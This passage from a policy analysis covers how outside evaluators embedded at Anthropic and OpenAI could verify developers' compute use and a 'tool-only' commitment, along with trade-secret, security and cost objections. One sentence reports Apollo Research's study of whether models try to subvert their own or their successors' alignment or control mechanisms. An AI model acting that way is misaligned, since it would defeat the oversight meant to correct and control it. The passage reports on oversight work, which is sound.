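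Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic gives compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access to the company's information instead. This suggests METR can see at least some compute records, though the announcement doesn't promise a full inventory. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

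METR had already used compute records for a different purpose, an 11-week study between August and October of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed data on training compute and concluded with confidence that faster growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

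Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. Readers therefore get METR's conclusion about compute but can't check it against the underlying evidence.

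OpenAI's program is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the list of resources assessors may receive, depending on their needs. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Chip inventories, allocation records and scheduler logs aren't on it, but OpenAI doesn't present the list as complete.

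The individual assessments don't mention a compute audit either. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of alignment tests and says the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

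METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to providing the evidence needed to verify a tool-only commitment. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including checkpoints and records of what the model did during training. These could show whether that run produced an agent. METR would need scheduler logs for the whole fleet to know whether there were other runs.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

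Developers have reason to keep compute records private, because a competitor who saw the job logs could learn how much a company spends on each training method and perhaps when its next model will be ready. Chip counts reveal less. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because a list of data centers doesn't contain a company's models or algorithms. OpenAI has already published its power capacity, and Amazon has published a count of its Trainium2 chips.

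Inspectors also don't need to publish what they see. METR set a useful precedent when it answered a question about training compute without giving the figures. An evaluator with access to the logs could report that at most 0.5% of chip-hours remained unexplained and leave out the total.

Security is a more serious objection. Monitoring equipment inside a data center could give an attacker a new way to reach the models, and governments will be reluctant to expose chips that do military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem for some agreements. Cankaya proposes keeping confidential data inside the facility and releasing only the results that both sides agreed on in advance. No one has yet shown that this works against a capable government, and Cankaya asks security experts to find mistakes in the draft.

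Even a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Inventories, contracts and scheduler logs should be cheap to give inspectors because companies need them to run their business, though checking them would still take staff. New monitoring hardware costs more. Cankaya thinks it will have to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. For a B200 at $33,000 to $42,000, 1% is about $330 to $420. These percentages are design targets, and nobody has built the full system at a price that would test them.

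Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it, so they would limit it to large-scale computing. That limit is awkward for a tool-only commitment, because a developer can train an agent with far fewer chips. Inspecting the large developers' complete job logs would cover small runs on their own clusters without also inspecting every university and startup with a few dozen GPUs.
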